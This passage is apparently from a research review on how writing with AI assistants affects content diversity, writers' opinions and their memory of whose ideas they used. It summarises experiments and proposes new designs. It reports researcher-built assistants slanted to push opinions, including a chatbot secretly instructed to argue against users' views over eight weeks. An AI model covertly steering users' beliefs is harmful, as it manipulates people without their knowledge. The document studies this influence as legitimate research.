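An older experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), reached a more reassuring conclusion. It used 300 short argumentative essays by 38 freelance writers. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with OpenAI's GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Each model supplied about a third of the characters in the essays written with it.

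Padmakumar and He compared each essay's main points with those of the other essays on the same question. The average similarity was 0.154 for essays written without AI, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant.

The researchers then used the keystroke logs to find what had reduced the diversity. InstructGPT's text repeated common five-word phrases more, while the text that people typed had about the same pattern of phrases as the essays people wrote alone. The points credited to the writers were also no more alike when they used InstructGPT than when they used GPT-3. Padmakumar and He concluded that the assistance had not affected the writers' choice of words or arguments.

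The first half of that conclusion has better evidence than the second. The researchers credited each point to whoever had produced more than half the characters in the sentence whose wording overlapped with it most. A writer who read a suggestion, dismissed it and then put the same idea into their own words, as Bhat and colleagues' participants described, would therefore get the credit.

The comparison of the writers' points also lacked a baseline without AI. Padmakumar and He explain that the points a person types in a co-written essay are only some of the points they would make alone, so the two sets are not directly comparable. They instead compared people who wrote with GPT-3 to people who wrote with InstructGPT. If both models had influenced people's arguments to the same degree, that comparison would have found no difference.

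Their results for GPT-3 are another reason not to treat diversity as a measure of influence, because they show that an AI can supply a large part of what people argue without making them all argue the same thing. In a typical essay written with GPT-3, about 40% of the main points came from the model, yet these essays were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. The five continuations GPT-3 offered at a time resembled each other about half as much as InstructGPT's did.

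### Light and heavy users

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use a chatbot however they liked. They classed 28 of these 55 as light users, because they reported that the AI had generated less than 40% of their text and their chat logs supported this. The other 27 were heavy users.

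Heavy users' essays were neutral on the question 68.9% more often, in relative terms, than the control group's. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the controls did, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings were similar to the controls'. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the light users' essays were spread among the control group's, while the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster of their own.

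The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone without a firm opinion about money and happiness might let the AI write more of the essay, and might also have written a neutral essay without it. Light users may have had stronger opinions or more confidence as writers. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure comes from comparing only the heavy users with the controls.

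A light user's essay can still contain many AI ideas. One light user asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness and received a list of seven ways, including basic needs, experiences and freedom. The person then argued, in the same order as the list, that money pays for food, shelter and health, allows travel and lasting memories, and brings freedom. Much of the essay's plan seems to have come from the AI, even though the writer used their own words.

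Yet a control participant, who had no AI, also argued that money can provide food, a safe home and medical care. The chatbot may have offered arguments that many people would have thought of anyway. An essay built on such arguments would appear among the control essays on a map of meaning even if the writer had taken all of them from the AI. But the light users' essays cited expert opinion, which the control essays rarely did.

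### What the different measures would detect

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Suppose the employee writing about home working sees the AI's suggestion that junior staff learn by overhearing their colleagues, rejects it, and types, "Our trainees ask more questions by chat than they ever did across a desk." The suggestion prompted this sentence, but most of the measures would miss that.

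| Measure | What it would record for the employee's sentence |
|---|---|
| Topic, as in Bhat and colleagues | A match, because both sentences are about trainees |
| Stance, as in Abdulhai and colleagues | The employee's own view, which opposes the AI's |
| Wording, as in Welzel and Vincent | Almost no similarity |
| Source of the main point, as in Padmakumar and He | The employee, who typed every character |
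| Diversity across writers | No loss, unless many colleagues also write about trainees |

Only the topic measure would connect this sentence to the AI, but it would record the same match if the employee had planned to write about trainees all along. It is therefore more likely than the other measures to find influence where there is none, while they are more likely to miss real influence. Padmakumar and He's finding that people's own phrases stayed as varied as before is compatible with Bhat and colleagues' finding that people pick up topics. Padmakumar and He also make the broader claim that the writers' arguments were unaffected, but their method could not establish this.

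Some of the difference may also be real, because the assistants worked differently. Bhat and colleagues studied an assistant that was deliberately slanted and showed a single suggestion whenever the writer paused. Padmakumar and He's writers asked for suggestions when they wanted them, had five to choose from, and used models that weren't set up to take a side. Writers who can choose when to see suggestions have more time to settle on a topic before reading them.

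## Does writing with a biased assistant change what the writer believes?

Writing with a biased assistant shifts the opinions people report soon afterwards, by almost half a point on a five-point scale in one experiment. Opinions may shift even among people who accept none of the assistant's text, but the evidence for that is weaker than some news reports suggest. It is unclear how long the shift lasts, or whether assistants that nobody has deliberately biased also cause it.

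### The first demonstration

In the 2023 social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote alone, with the favourable assistant, or with the critical one. Everyone then took a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers separated this question from the writing task to make people less likely to give the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

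In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. The effect on participants' essays was more than twice as large, at about 0.5 standard deviations towards the assistant's side.

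The experiment covered only one topic, which the researchers chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. They did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand. These recollections differed between the groups by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made the groups' real earlier opinions about equal. Writing with the assistant probably changed how some people remembered their earlier view. If so, when a writer sincerely says they "always thought that", it is weak evidence that they held the opinion before using the assistant.

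The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of writing with an assistant from the effect of reading its arguments. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new information was the whole explanation, because the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving there gradually. But the assistant began making suggestions the first time the writer paused, so an argument could have persuaded someone early on.

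### A larger test on five issues

Several of the same researchers addressed these gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 participants each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another used an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which writers could accept with the tab key. The third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. In the survey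 afterwards, the researchers mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes") where 3 meant "not sure". An average shift of that size could mean that half the writers moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning towards yes, while the rest stayed where they were, or that a few people moved a long way.

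In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used the newer GPT-4, and its suggestions favored the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment.

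People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group did not move. This answers two objections to the 2023 experiment. The effect isn't limited to social media, and it appears when researchers compare people's opinions with their earlier answers instead of with their memories of what they thought.

However, the control group had no AI, so the comparison combines the effect of the slant with any effect of using an assistant. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) separated these effects by giving some people a neutral chatbot. People who asked a politically biased chatbot about a policy moved towards its side more often than people who asked the neutral one. For instance, Republicans who used a liberal chatbot supported conservative policies less than Republicans who used the neutral one. Most participants began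 by asking what the policy was, so many of them may not have had a firm opinion beforehand.

### Reading the arguments is less effective

In the first experiment, the assistant changed opinions more than the fixed list of arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant changes opinions partly by leading people to include biased views in their own writing. An earlier version of their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, said only that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the influence.

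The earlier, more cautious wording fits the study's design better, because the list and the suggestions differed in more than whether people wrote with them. People read the list before they began, but the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. Each suggestion also continued the writer's own sentence, so its argument could appear when it was most relevant. Text at the cursor is also harder to ignore than a list, which people can skim. Any of these differences could have made the assistant more persuasive than the list, even if putting an argument into one's essay had no effect of its own.

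A fairer test would show the list group the same phrases, at the same moments, in a panel that did not let them insert the text. If the original assistant still moved opinions more, the likely reason would be that people could accept its text. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism.

### Warnings did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", the senior researcher Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "and nothing helped." The researchers had expected people who knew about the bias to resist it.

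The study divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a small effect of the warnings. But the result suggests that knowing an assistant is biased isn't enough to correct for its influence. Writers also have to know how far it has moved their opinion, and most participants disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

A warning can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. Those participants were in an open argument, where they could discount what a chatbot they distrusted said. A writing suggestion looks more like a draft of the writer's own next sentence, which may be why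 people do not treat it as a claim from a biased source. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two settings directly.

About three-quarters of the people who had the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Jakesch and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. These figures probably exaggerate how many people missed the slant, because "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, and someone could agree because they found a one-sided suggestion reasonable.

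### Writers who accepted nothing

About 30% of the participants with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its text. Their opinions matter most for the question of rewriting, because they wrote every word of their essays themselves. Dolan writes that the shift occurred "even among" these people. If that is right, AI text can change writers' opinions even when they use none of it.

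But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Science News and Scientific American also write "including". This may mean only that the average shifted across everyone who had an assistant, with these people counted in it. For example, if the 30% who accepted nothing had not moved, the other 70% would have needed to move by about 0.64 points to produce an average shift of 0.45 points.

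A separate figure for the people who accepted no suggestions would also be hard to interpret, because they selected themselves. In the 2023 experiment, about a quarter of the writers accepted none, and people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer. Writers also refuse suggestions for other reasons. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues thought a suggestion was "fine" but preferred to "articulate in my own way what I want to say". Another turned one down because they had no personal experience of what it described.

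Comparing these people with the whole control group could therefore give almost any answer. In an invented example, half of all writers start at 4 on the scale, in favour of testing, and half start at 2, so the control group averages 3.0. Thirty writers refuse every suggestion:

| Who refuses | Their average before writing | True effect of the assistant | Their average afterwards | Apparent effect, compared with the control group |
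|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 opponents and 6 supporters | 2.4 | +0.3 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| 10 opponents and 20 supporters | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |

In the first row, the assistant persuades people but seems to push them away from its view, while in the second it has no effect but seems to persuade them. The 2023 evidence makes the first row more likely, because people who disagreed with the assistant refused its suggestions more often. A shift towards the assistant's view among people who accepted no suggestions would then be larger than it looks, because they probably started further from it.

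The fair comparison is with people in the control group who would also have refused. Let *A*(1) be the amount of AI text a person would accept if they had the assistant. The effect on people who would accept nothing is the average of

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among people with *A*(1) = 0,

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are a person's opinion after writing with and without the assistant. Researchers can observe *Y*(1) for the people who had an assistant and refused its text. They need *Y*(0) from similar people in the control group, but those people never had an assistant, so nobody knows which of them would have refused.

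For the second experiment, researchers could match each person who accepted no suggestions with control participants who had given the same answer weeks before. This would remove the difference in starting opinions, but people with firm opinions may be both more likely to refuse suggestions and less likely to change their minds.

A new experiment could avoid the problem by first having everyone write about an unrelated topic with an assistant. The researchers would then randomly assign the people who refused all its text to write the main essay with or without the biased assistant. Alternatively, they could show randomly chosen participants suggestions that can't be accepted. Everyone would then have to write in their own words, so the choice to accept or refuse text would no longer affect the comparison.

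Even a clear result from such an experiment would cover only some kinds of rewrite. People who accept nothing may ignore a suggestion, argue against it or paraphrase it. If the assistant suggests that "standardised tests hold every school to the same measure" and the writer types "at least the exam is the same for everybody", the writer has paraphrased the AI's argument, but the log records no accepted text. Another writer in the same group might have looked away from the screen, so the group's average reveals little about the effect of paraphrasing.

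The researchers' paper attributes part of the influence to people including biased views in their writing, while Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". Despite the apparent tension, both could be true if people who reject the AI's sentences still write about its ideas. The topics in the text people typed themselves suggest that this sometimes happens.

None of these participants began with a complete AI draft. The influence could be stronger on someone who edits a full draft, because they read a whole argument instead of a 24-word phrase, or weaker, because they may have settled their opinion before asking for the draft.

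### Assistants that nobody has slanted

The researchers gave their assistants a strong bias to find out what such a tool could do. Jakesch and colleagues expected most commercial assistants to have less definite opinions. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Newer models may argue better, but a short phrase suggested at the cursor leaves little room for an argument.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. They asked 1,501 people in Britain to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposal. An AI then wrote its own version from the person's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

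People changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. Yet readers who didn't know who had written the paragraphs rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and rated the writers 7.8 points more confident. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, the researchers warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own.

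An ordinary assistant can therefore distort an opinion without favouring either side, by making whatever the writer already thinks sound stronger. In the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues collected, however, heavy chatbot users were more often neutral. The difference may be that Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI the writer's position, while Abdulhai and colleagues let people ask for whatever they wanted.

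Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not what the writers believed, but one result raises the question of whether the writers' beliefs changed. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI may have expressed an existing opinion more accurately than the writer could, or reading a confident statement of the opinion may have made the writer hold it more strongly. Asking the writers to rate their agreement again after editing would help distinguish these explanations.

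### Influence in everyday use

Each participant in the co-writing experiments used the biased assistant once. Jakesch and colleagues suggested that testing a single use underestimates the assistant's influence, because people use real assistants repeatedly. A field experiment on chatbots gives some reason to doubt that the effect simply accumulates.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or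 0.49 points. This larger shift is close to the one from writing a single essay with a biased assistant, although the issues and survey questions were different.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of opportunity may not be the whole explanation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it few, yet their opinions did not change any more.

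Co-writing is different because a person writing about a contested issue is already thinking about it, and a biased assistant can comment on it at every pause. The half-point shift therefore estimates the effect of writing about such an issue with a strongly biased tool. It does not measure how often people do that, so multiplying it by the number of people who write with AI would greatly exaggerate the effect on public opinion.

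### How long the shift lasts

Both co-writing studies measured opinions soon after the essay. Jakesch and colleagues called the shift "likely transient" when discussing the risk to participants, but they did not test this. Dolan lists whether the shift lasts for weeks or months as an open question for the newer experiments.

The closest evidence comes from a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to make a positive case or to give a balanced account. They then asked them the same five survey questions repeatedly over about nine weeks. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view of social media.

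| Time since the first survey | All five questions | Less agreement that scientists consider it harmful | More agreement that it does more good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0.173 | 0.187 | 0.072 |
| 3 weeks | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.047 (n.s.) |
| 8 weeks | 0.060 (n.s.) | 0.105 | −0.004 (n.s.) |
| About 9 weeks | 0.027 (n.s.) | 0.065 (n.s.) | 0.006 (n.s.) |

The abbreviation "n.s." means not statistically significant. Nearly 60% of the overall shift remained after three weeks, but only about a sixth after nine. The nine-week estimate is imprecise (95% interval roughly −0.06 to 0.11), so a modest effect could have remained.

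The change in people's beliefs about what scientists think seems to have lasted longer than the change in their overall opinion of social media. It was still detectable after eight weeks, when overall opinion had returned to the level of the comparison group. A person could forget being persuaded and return to their old opinion, yet remember a factual claim from the conversation and use it in a later judgement. This is one pattern among five questions and several surveys, so it needs to be tested separately.

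These people talked to a chatbot rather than writing an essay, so the shift from co-writing could fade faster or more slowly. Researchers could find out by asking participants for their opinions again a few weeks after they wrote. They could also test participants' judgement by asking them to assess a new case on the same issue without AI help, such as a school's plan to drop standardised tests.

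## Does restating an idea in one's own words weaken its hold or strengthen it?

Rewriting an AI's idea probably strengthens its hold more often than it weakens it, but the evidence is indirect. People who argue for a view in their own words tend to move towards it, and people who work on someone else's idea often later remember it as their own. However, in most of the experiments on belief, people had to invent arguments, which paraphrasing doesn't require, and the experiments on memory did not measure belief.

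To put the AI's sentence about junior staff into new words, the employee has to work out what it claims. They might then notice that their own trainees are doing well at home and drop the point. Rewriting would then filter out claims the writer doesn't believe. Alternatively, the effort of finding the words might make the claim feel like the employee's own conclusion, so that they hold it more firmly than if they had pasted the sentence in. Psychologists were testing versions of this ownership hypothesis decades before AI writing tools existed.

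### Talking oneself into a view

In experiments published in 1954 and 1956, Janis and King had people improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that the speakers' private opinions moved towards that position, and moved further than those of people who only heard a speech or who read out a prepared one while concentrating on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments, but Festinger and Carlsmith considered the evidence for this inconclusive.

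Paraphrasing falls somewhere between improvising and reading aloud, because the writer chooses the words but not the argument. If people are persuaded by inventing arguments, an employee who only rewords the AI's sentence should change their opinion little, and less than one who takes the point "cost to junior staff" from an outline and supplies the reason from memory.

Improvising does not always change attitudes more than passive exposure does. In the experiment reported in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, it did so only on issues of high importance.

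A much larger test supports the basic effect. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, who wrote either an essay against their own opinion or a neutral one. The two groups' attitudes differed significantly. But no group only read the opposing arguments, so thinking about them may have been enough to produce the difference, without writing the essay.

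Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, found that people's opinions can shift before they write anything. He told 50 students that they would write an essay supporting either general or specialised college education, had them judge ten arguments, and then asked for their opinions, ending the study before they wrote the essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher numbers favour specialised education, students who expected to defend it averaged 12.0 and those who expected to defend general education averaged 9.4. Someone about to turn an AI draft into their own memo may likewise become more receptive to its side before changing a word.

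### Remembering one's own version

Writing can also change what people remember of the facts. In a 1978 experiment by Higgins and Rholes, participants read about a man whose behaviour could seem either adventurous or reckless, then wrote a description of him for someone they believed liked or disliked him. They slanted the description to suit the reader. When they later tried to recall the original text, their memories had the same slant, even if their first attempt came two weeks later. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. It did not occur when people expected to write the description but never did.

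*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) found that writing a description was not enough by itself to change what the writer remembered. The researchers had 65 students in Cologne describe "Michael" to a reader called "Armin", who supposedly had to identify him from the description. Ten minutes later, they told some students that Armin had succeeded and others that he had failed. Coders then rated the tone of what the students recalled on a scale from −5 to +5.

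| What the students heard | Wrote for a reader who liked Michael | Wrote for a reader who disliked him |
|---|---|---|
| Armin identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| Armin did not identify him | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Both groups had slanted their descriptions before hearing the result, but only the first showed a reliable slant in memory. In a second experiment, the slant in memory also did not appear when the reader belonged to a different social group. Echterhoff and his co-authors conclude that people adopt their own description when they feel that they and the reader share a valid view of the matter.

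This suggests that an employee who rewrites an AI draft for a manager they don't respect may keep their own view of the evidence. If they trust the manager and the manager accepts the rewrite, they may later remember the evidence as the rewrite presented it. The comparison is loose because the slant in these experiments came from the reader's attitude, not from a draft.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

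People usually remember material they produced better than material they only read, which is called the generation effect. But Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) point out in *The AI Memory Gap* that when people's own material closely resembles someone else's, producing it can make them worse at remembering which material was theirs. They may then present another person's idea as their own without realising it, an error called unconscious plagiarism.

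Stark, Perfect and Newstead showed in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005) that people who improve someone else's idea are more likely to mistake it for their own. Perfect and Stark repeated the test in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012). Students in groups of four took turns suggesting new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each student then wrote three improvements to some of the group's ideas, imagined some of the other ideas, and did not return to the rest. A week later, they tried to recall only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

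On average, the 27 students wrongly claimed as their own about 1.4 of every 12 of other people's ideas that they had improved. They claimed 0.5 of every 12 they had imagined and 0.3 of every 12 they had not revisited. A second experiment, on ways to improve the university and the city, had a similar result. It made no difference whether students improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's.

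Earlier experiments by the same group help explain the error. Imagining an idea that someone else had already improved did not increase false claims, so the extra detail was not the cause. Improving an idea twice could raise false claims to 13 times the usual level, and offering people money to avoid the error did not remove the effect. Perfect and Stark propose that people use the memory of mental effort as a sign that an idea was theirs, and that improving an idea takes much the same effort as having one.

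Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember which ideas and wording came from an AI. For each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, 184 participants gave five solutions of a few keywords each. They then wrote a sentence about each solution. For half the ideas and half the sentences, they had to copy text from a chatbot and could only delete parts of it. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support.

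| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When participants had put an AI idea into their own sentence, they correctly identified where the idea came from less often than chance. They were still fairly confident, and their confidence in this condition did not predict whether they were right. A conference that asks authors to disclose AI help with their hypotheses, as ICLR does, may therefore get sincere but wrong answers unless the authors have kept their chat logs.

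Participants mistook an AI idea for their own about 21% of the time when they had copied the AI's sentence, and about 62% of the time when they had written the sentence themselves. This is weaker support for the ownership hypothesis than it appears, because the test showed participants only the sentence, not the original keywords. More than half said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length, so they may have assumed that a sentence that sounded like theirs contained their own idea. The same assumption would explain why they often credited the AI with their own ideas when it had written the sentence. Showing people the idea without either version of the sentence would test whether rewriting had changed their memory of the idea itself.

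Claiming an idea is also different from believing it. A student can remember suggesting a brick as a doorstop and think it a poor suggestion. Greenwald lists the possibility that people accept arguments more readily when they think the arguments are their own. If so, forgetting the source would remove a reason for doubt. Neither Perfect and Stark nor Zindulka and colleagues measured whether people do. When Perfect and Stark asked their students for new ideas, the students, who were trying to avoid repetition, repeated improved ideas no more often than imagined ones, despite feeling a stronger sense of ownership over the improved ideas.

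### When rewriting can act as a filter

Greenwald's experiment also provides some evidence for the filter hypothesis. He scored the students' judgements of the ten arguments from −10 (entirely for general education) to +10 (entirely for specialised education). Students who expected to defend their own opinion averaged −3.9 if they preferred general education and +4.1 if they preferred specialised education. They accepted arguments for their own side and rejected many of the others. Students who expected to argue against their own opinion judged the two sides almost evenly, with averages of 0.0 and 1.7.

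A writer who intends to say what they already think therefore seems to filter the AI's claims, but more for agreement than for soundness. The employee who favours home working would probably discard the AI's claim about junior staff and keep a weak argument for home working. If they had agreed to turn the AI's case against home working into a memo, they might judge its claims more openly, which could correct a prejudice or lead them to accept a bad argument.

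Filtering also depends on what the writer knows. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) predicted that people who could recall little about an issue would rely on superficial features of a message, and found that long messages persuaded these people more than short ones did. An employee who has trained new staff can check the AI's claim against cases they remember, while someone who hasn't can make the sentence shorter and plainer but has little to check it against.

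Much rewriting can be done without asking whether the claim is true. A person can turn "learn the job by overhearing senior colleagues" into "pick up the work by listening to old hands" without considering whether people learn that way. Some of the writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues put in more thought, adding a personal example to a suggestion they had accepted. But they used the example to support the claim, much as students in Perfect and Stark's research improved other people's ideas, which led them to claim those ideas as their own.

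### Three explanations for the shift in co-writing

In an interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci named three possible reasons why writing with a biased assistant moves people's opinions. In cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when what they have written conflicts with what they believe, so they bring their stated opinion into line with the text. In self-perception, people infer their opinion from what they have written, much as a reader would. In biased scanning, one side's arguments come to mind more easily, so they count for more when people consider the issue.

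Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment is the classic evidence for dissonance. After an hour of tedious tasks, students agreed to tell the next participant that the work had been fun, for either $1 or $20. Those who received $1 later rated the tasks at +1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with −0.05 for those who received $20 and −0.45 for a control group that told no lie. According to the theory, $20 justified the lie, while students who received $1 resolved the conflict between what they had said and what they thought by deciding the tasks had been enjoyable.

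Later researchers varied whether people were free to refuse instead of how much they were paid, since an order, like a payment, gives people a reason to write something they don't believe. Vaidis and colleagues tested this version and found no significant difference between people who chose to write against their opinion and people who were told to. In *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024), the replication team agrees that this result does not disprove dissonance theory. But it does make dissonance a less convincing explanation for co-writing, where many people accept suggestions they already broadly agree with and so have little conflict to resolve.

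The explanations lead to different expectations for a writer who doesn't copy the AI's text:

| Explanation | Paraphrases the suggestion | Reads it and rejects it | Writes a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Moves towards the AI if the text conflicts with their opinion and they felt free to leave it out | Does not move | Moves away only if the rebuttal goes further than they believe |
| Self-perception | Moves towards the AI, especially if they had no firm opinion | Does not move, or moves slightly away | Moves away |
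| Biased scanning | Moves towards the AI, and further if they add supporting reasons | May move towards the AI if the argument stays in mind | Probably moves away, unless the AI's argument is easier to recall than the reply |

The explanations are easiest to tell apart when people reject the AI's suggestion. If people moved towards the AI's view after reading a suggestion and writing nothing on its theme, they would have no text of their own to justify or draw conclusions from. Biased scanning could still explain the shift, as it could for Greenwald's students, who never wrote their essays. But Greenwald cautioned that his results did not disprove the rival explanations.

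### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

To test this directly, researchers would record people's opinions, then a few weeks later randomly assign them to read the same AI text, copy it out, paraphrase every claim in it, or read something unrelated. Copying takes time and attention but requires no new wording, so comparing the paraphrasers with the copiers would isolate the effect of using one's own words.

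Let *P* and *C* be the average shifts towards the AI's position among the paraphrasers and the copiers. The ownership hypothesis predicts that

*P* − *C* > 0,

perhaps with a larger gap weeks later, when more people have forgotten where the argument came from. The filter hypothesis predicts a negative difference, at least for claims that don't survive scrutiny. The text should therefore mix sound and weak arguments, and the researchers should measure belief in each one. Otherwise paraphrasing could strengthen the sound arguments and weaken the others, and the average would hide both effects.

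People told to paraphrase every claim can't drop the ones they doubt, which is the main way rewriting would act as a filter. A fifth group should therefore rewrite the text until they agree with every sentence. All the groups would report their opinions immediately and again about six weeks later. In the later session, they would also say where each claim, shown on its own, had come from and judge a new case without AI.

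The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. That is 392 per group for a difference of 0.2, roughly the whole effect of the biased assistant in the 2023 social media experiment. Paraphrasing might add only half as much to the effect of copying, and detecting that would take nearly 1,600 per group. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers, but people who drop out before the second survey would raise them again.

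An older study comes close to this design. *Intelligence and opinion change through active participation* (Watts, 1977) compared writing an essay with passively reading messages, and varied how much the writers had to improvise and when their opinions were measured. Watts predicted that verbal intelligence would help people persuade themselves by writing only when the task required a lot of improvisation. If the same holds for AI text, skilled writers would be more likely than others to persuade themselves of a claim when they wrote from an outline and had to find the reasons themselves, but not when they merely paraphrased it.

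## Do many people using AI end up with the same ideas, even in their own words?

On average, people who use AI for a task produce slightly more similar ideas than people who do it alone, and rewording doesn't always remove the similarity. But in one large experiment, seeing AI ideas made people's own ideas more varied. It is uncertain whether the similarity lasts after people stop using AI, because the main evidence is a study of 61 students in which different measures gave conflicting results.

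Homogenization, in which people's texts or ideas become more alike, is visible only when someone compares many texts. If a thousand employees each get from a chatbot the claim that working from home harms junior staff, and each puts it into their own words, the claim may still be worth making. But it will look to their managers as if a thousand people reached the same conclusion independently.

### How researchers measure the diversity of ideas

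Suppose four employees write about working from home:

- "Remote work spares people the commute, but trainees learn less."
- "Nobody misses that morning train. New starters, though, pick up fewer skills."
- "I get two hours of driving back every day. Our apprentices have no one to copy."
- "Skipping traffic jams is a relief, yet juniors seldom see experts at their desks."

All four of these texts make the same two points, that staff save travel time and that new staff learn less. No word appears in more than one of them, so a measure of shared wording would show no overlap.

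One way to detect this is to count ideas. A person or a language model lists each text's points and groups those that mean the same. The four texts contain eight points but only two distinct ones, while four texts with nothing in common would contain eight. A simple count ignores how popular each idea is, so some researchers calculate an effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

where *p* is each idea's share of all the points. Two equally common ideas give a value of 2. If seven of the eight points were about travel, the value would fall to about 1.5, although the count would still be two.

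The other way is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers like the ones LUAR produces for style, but usually based more on meaning. Researchers average the cosine similarity of all the pairs. Pairing every point with every point in the other three texts gives 24 pairs, and in half of them both points are the same. If the model scored those pairs at 0.8 and the rest at 0.3 (invented values), the average would be 0.55. If all eight points were different, it would be 0.3. Embeddings make it practical to compare thousands of texts, but they are also affected by topic, length and style, so a high average doesn't prove that people had the same ideas.

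### The first experiments

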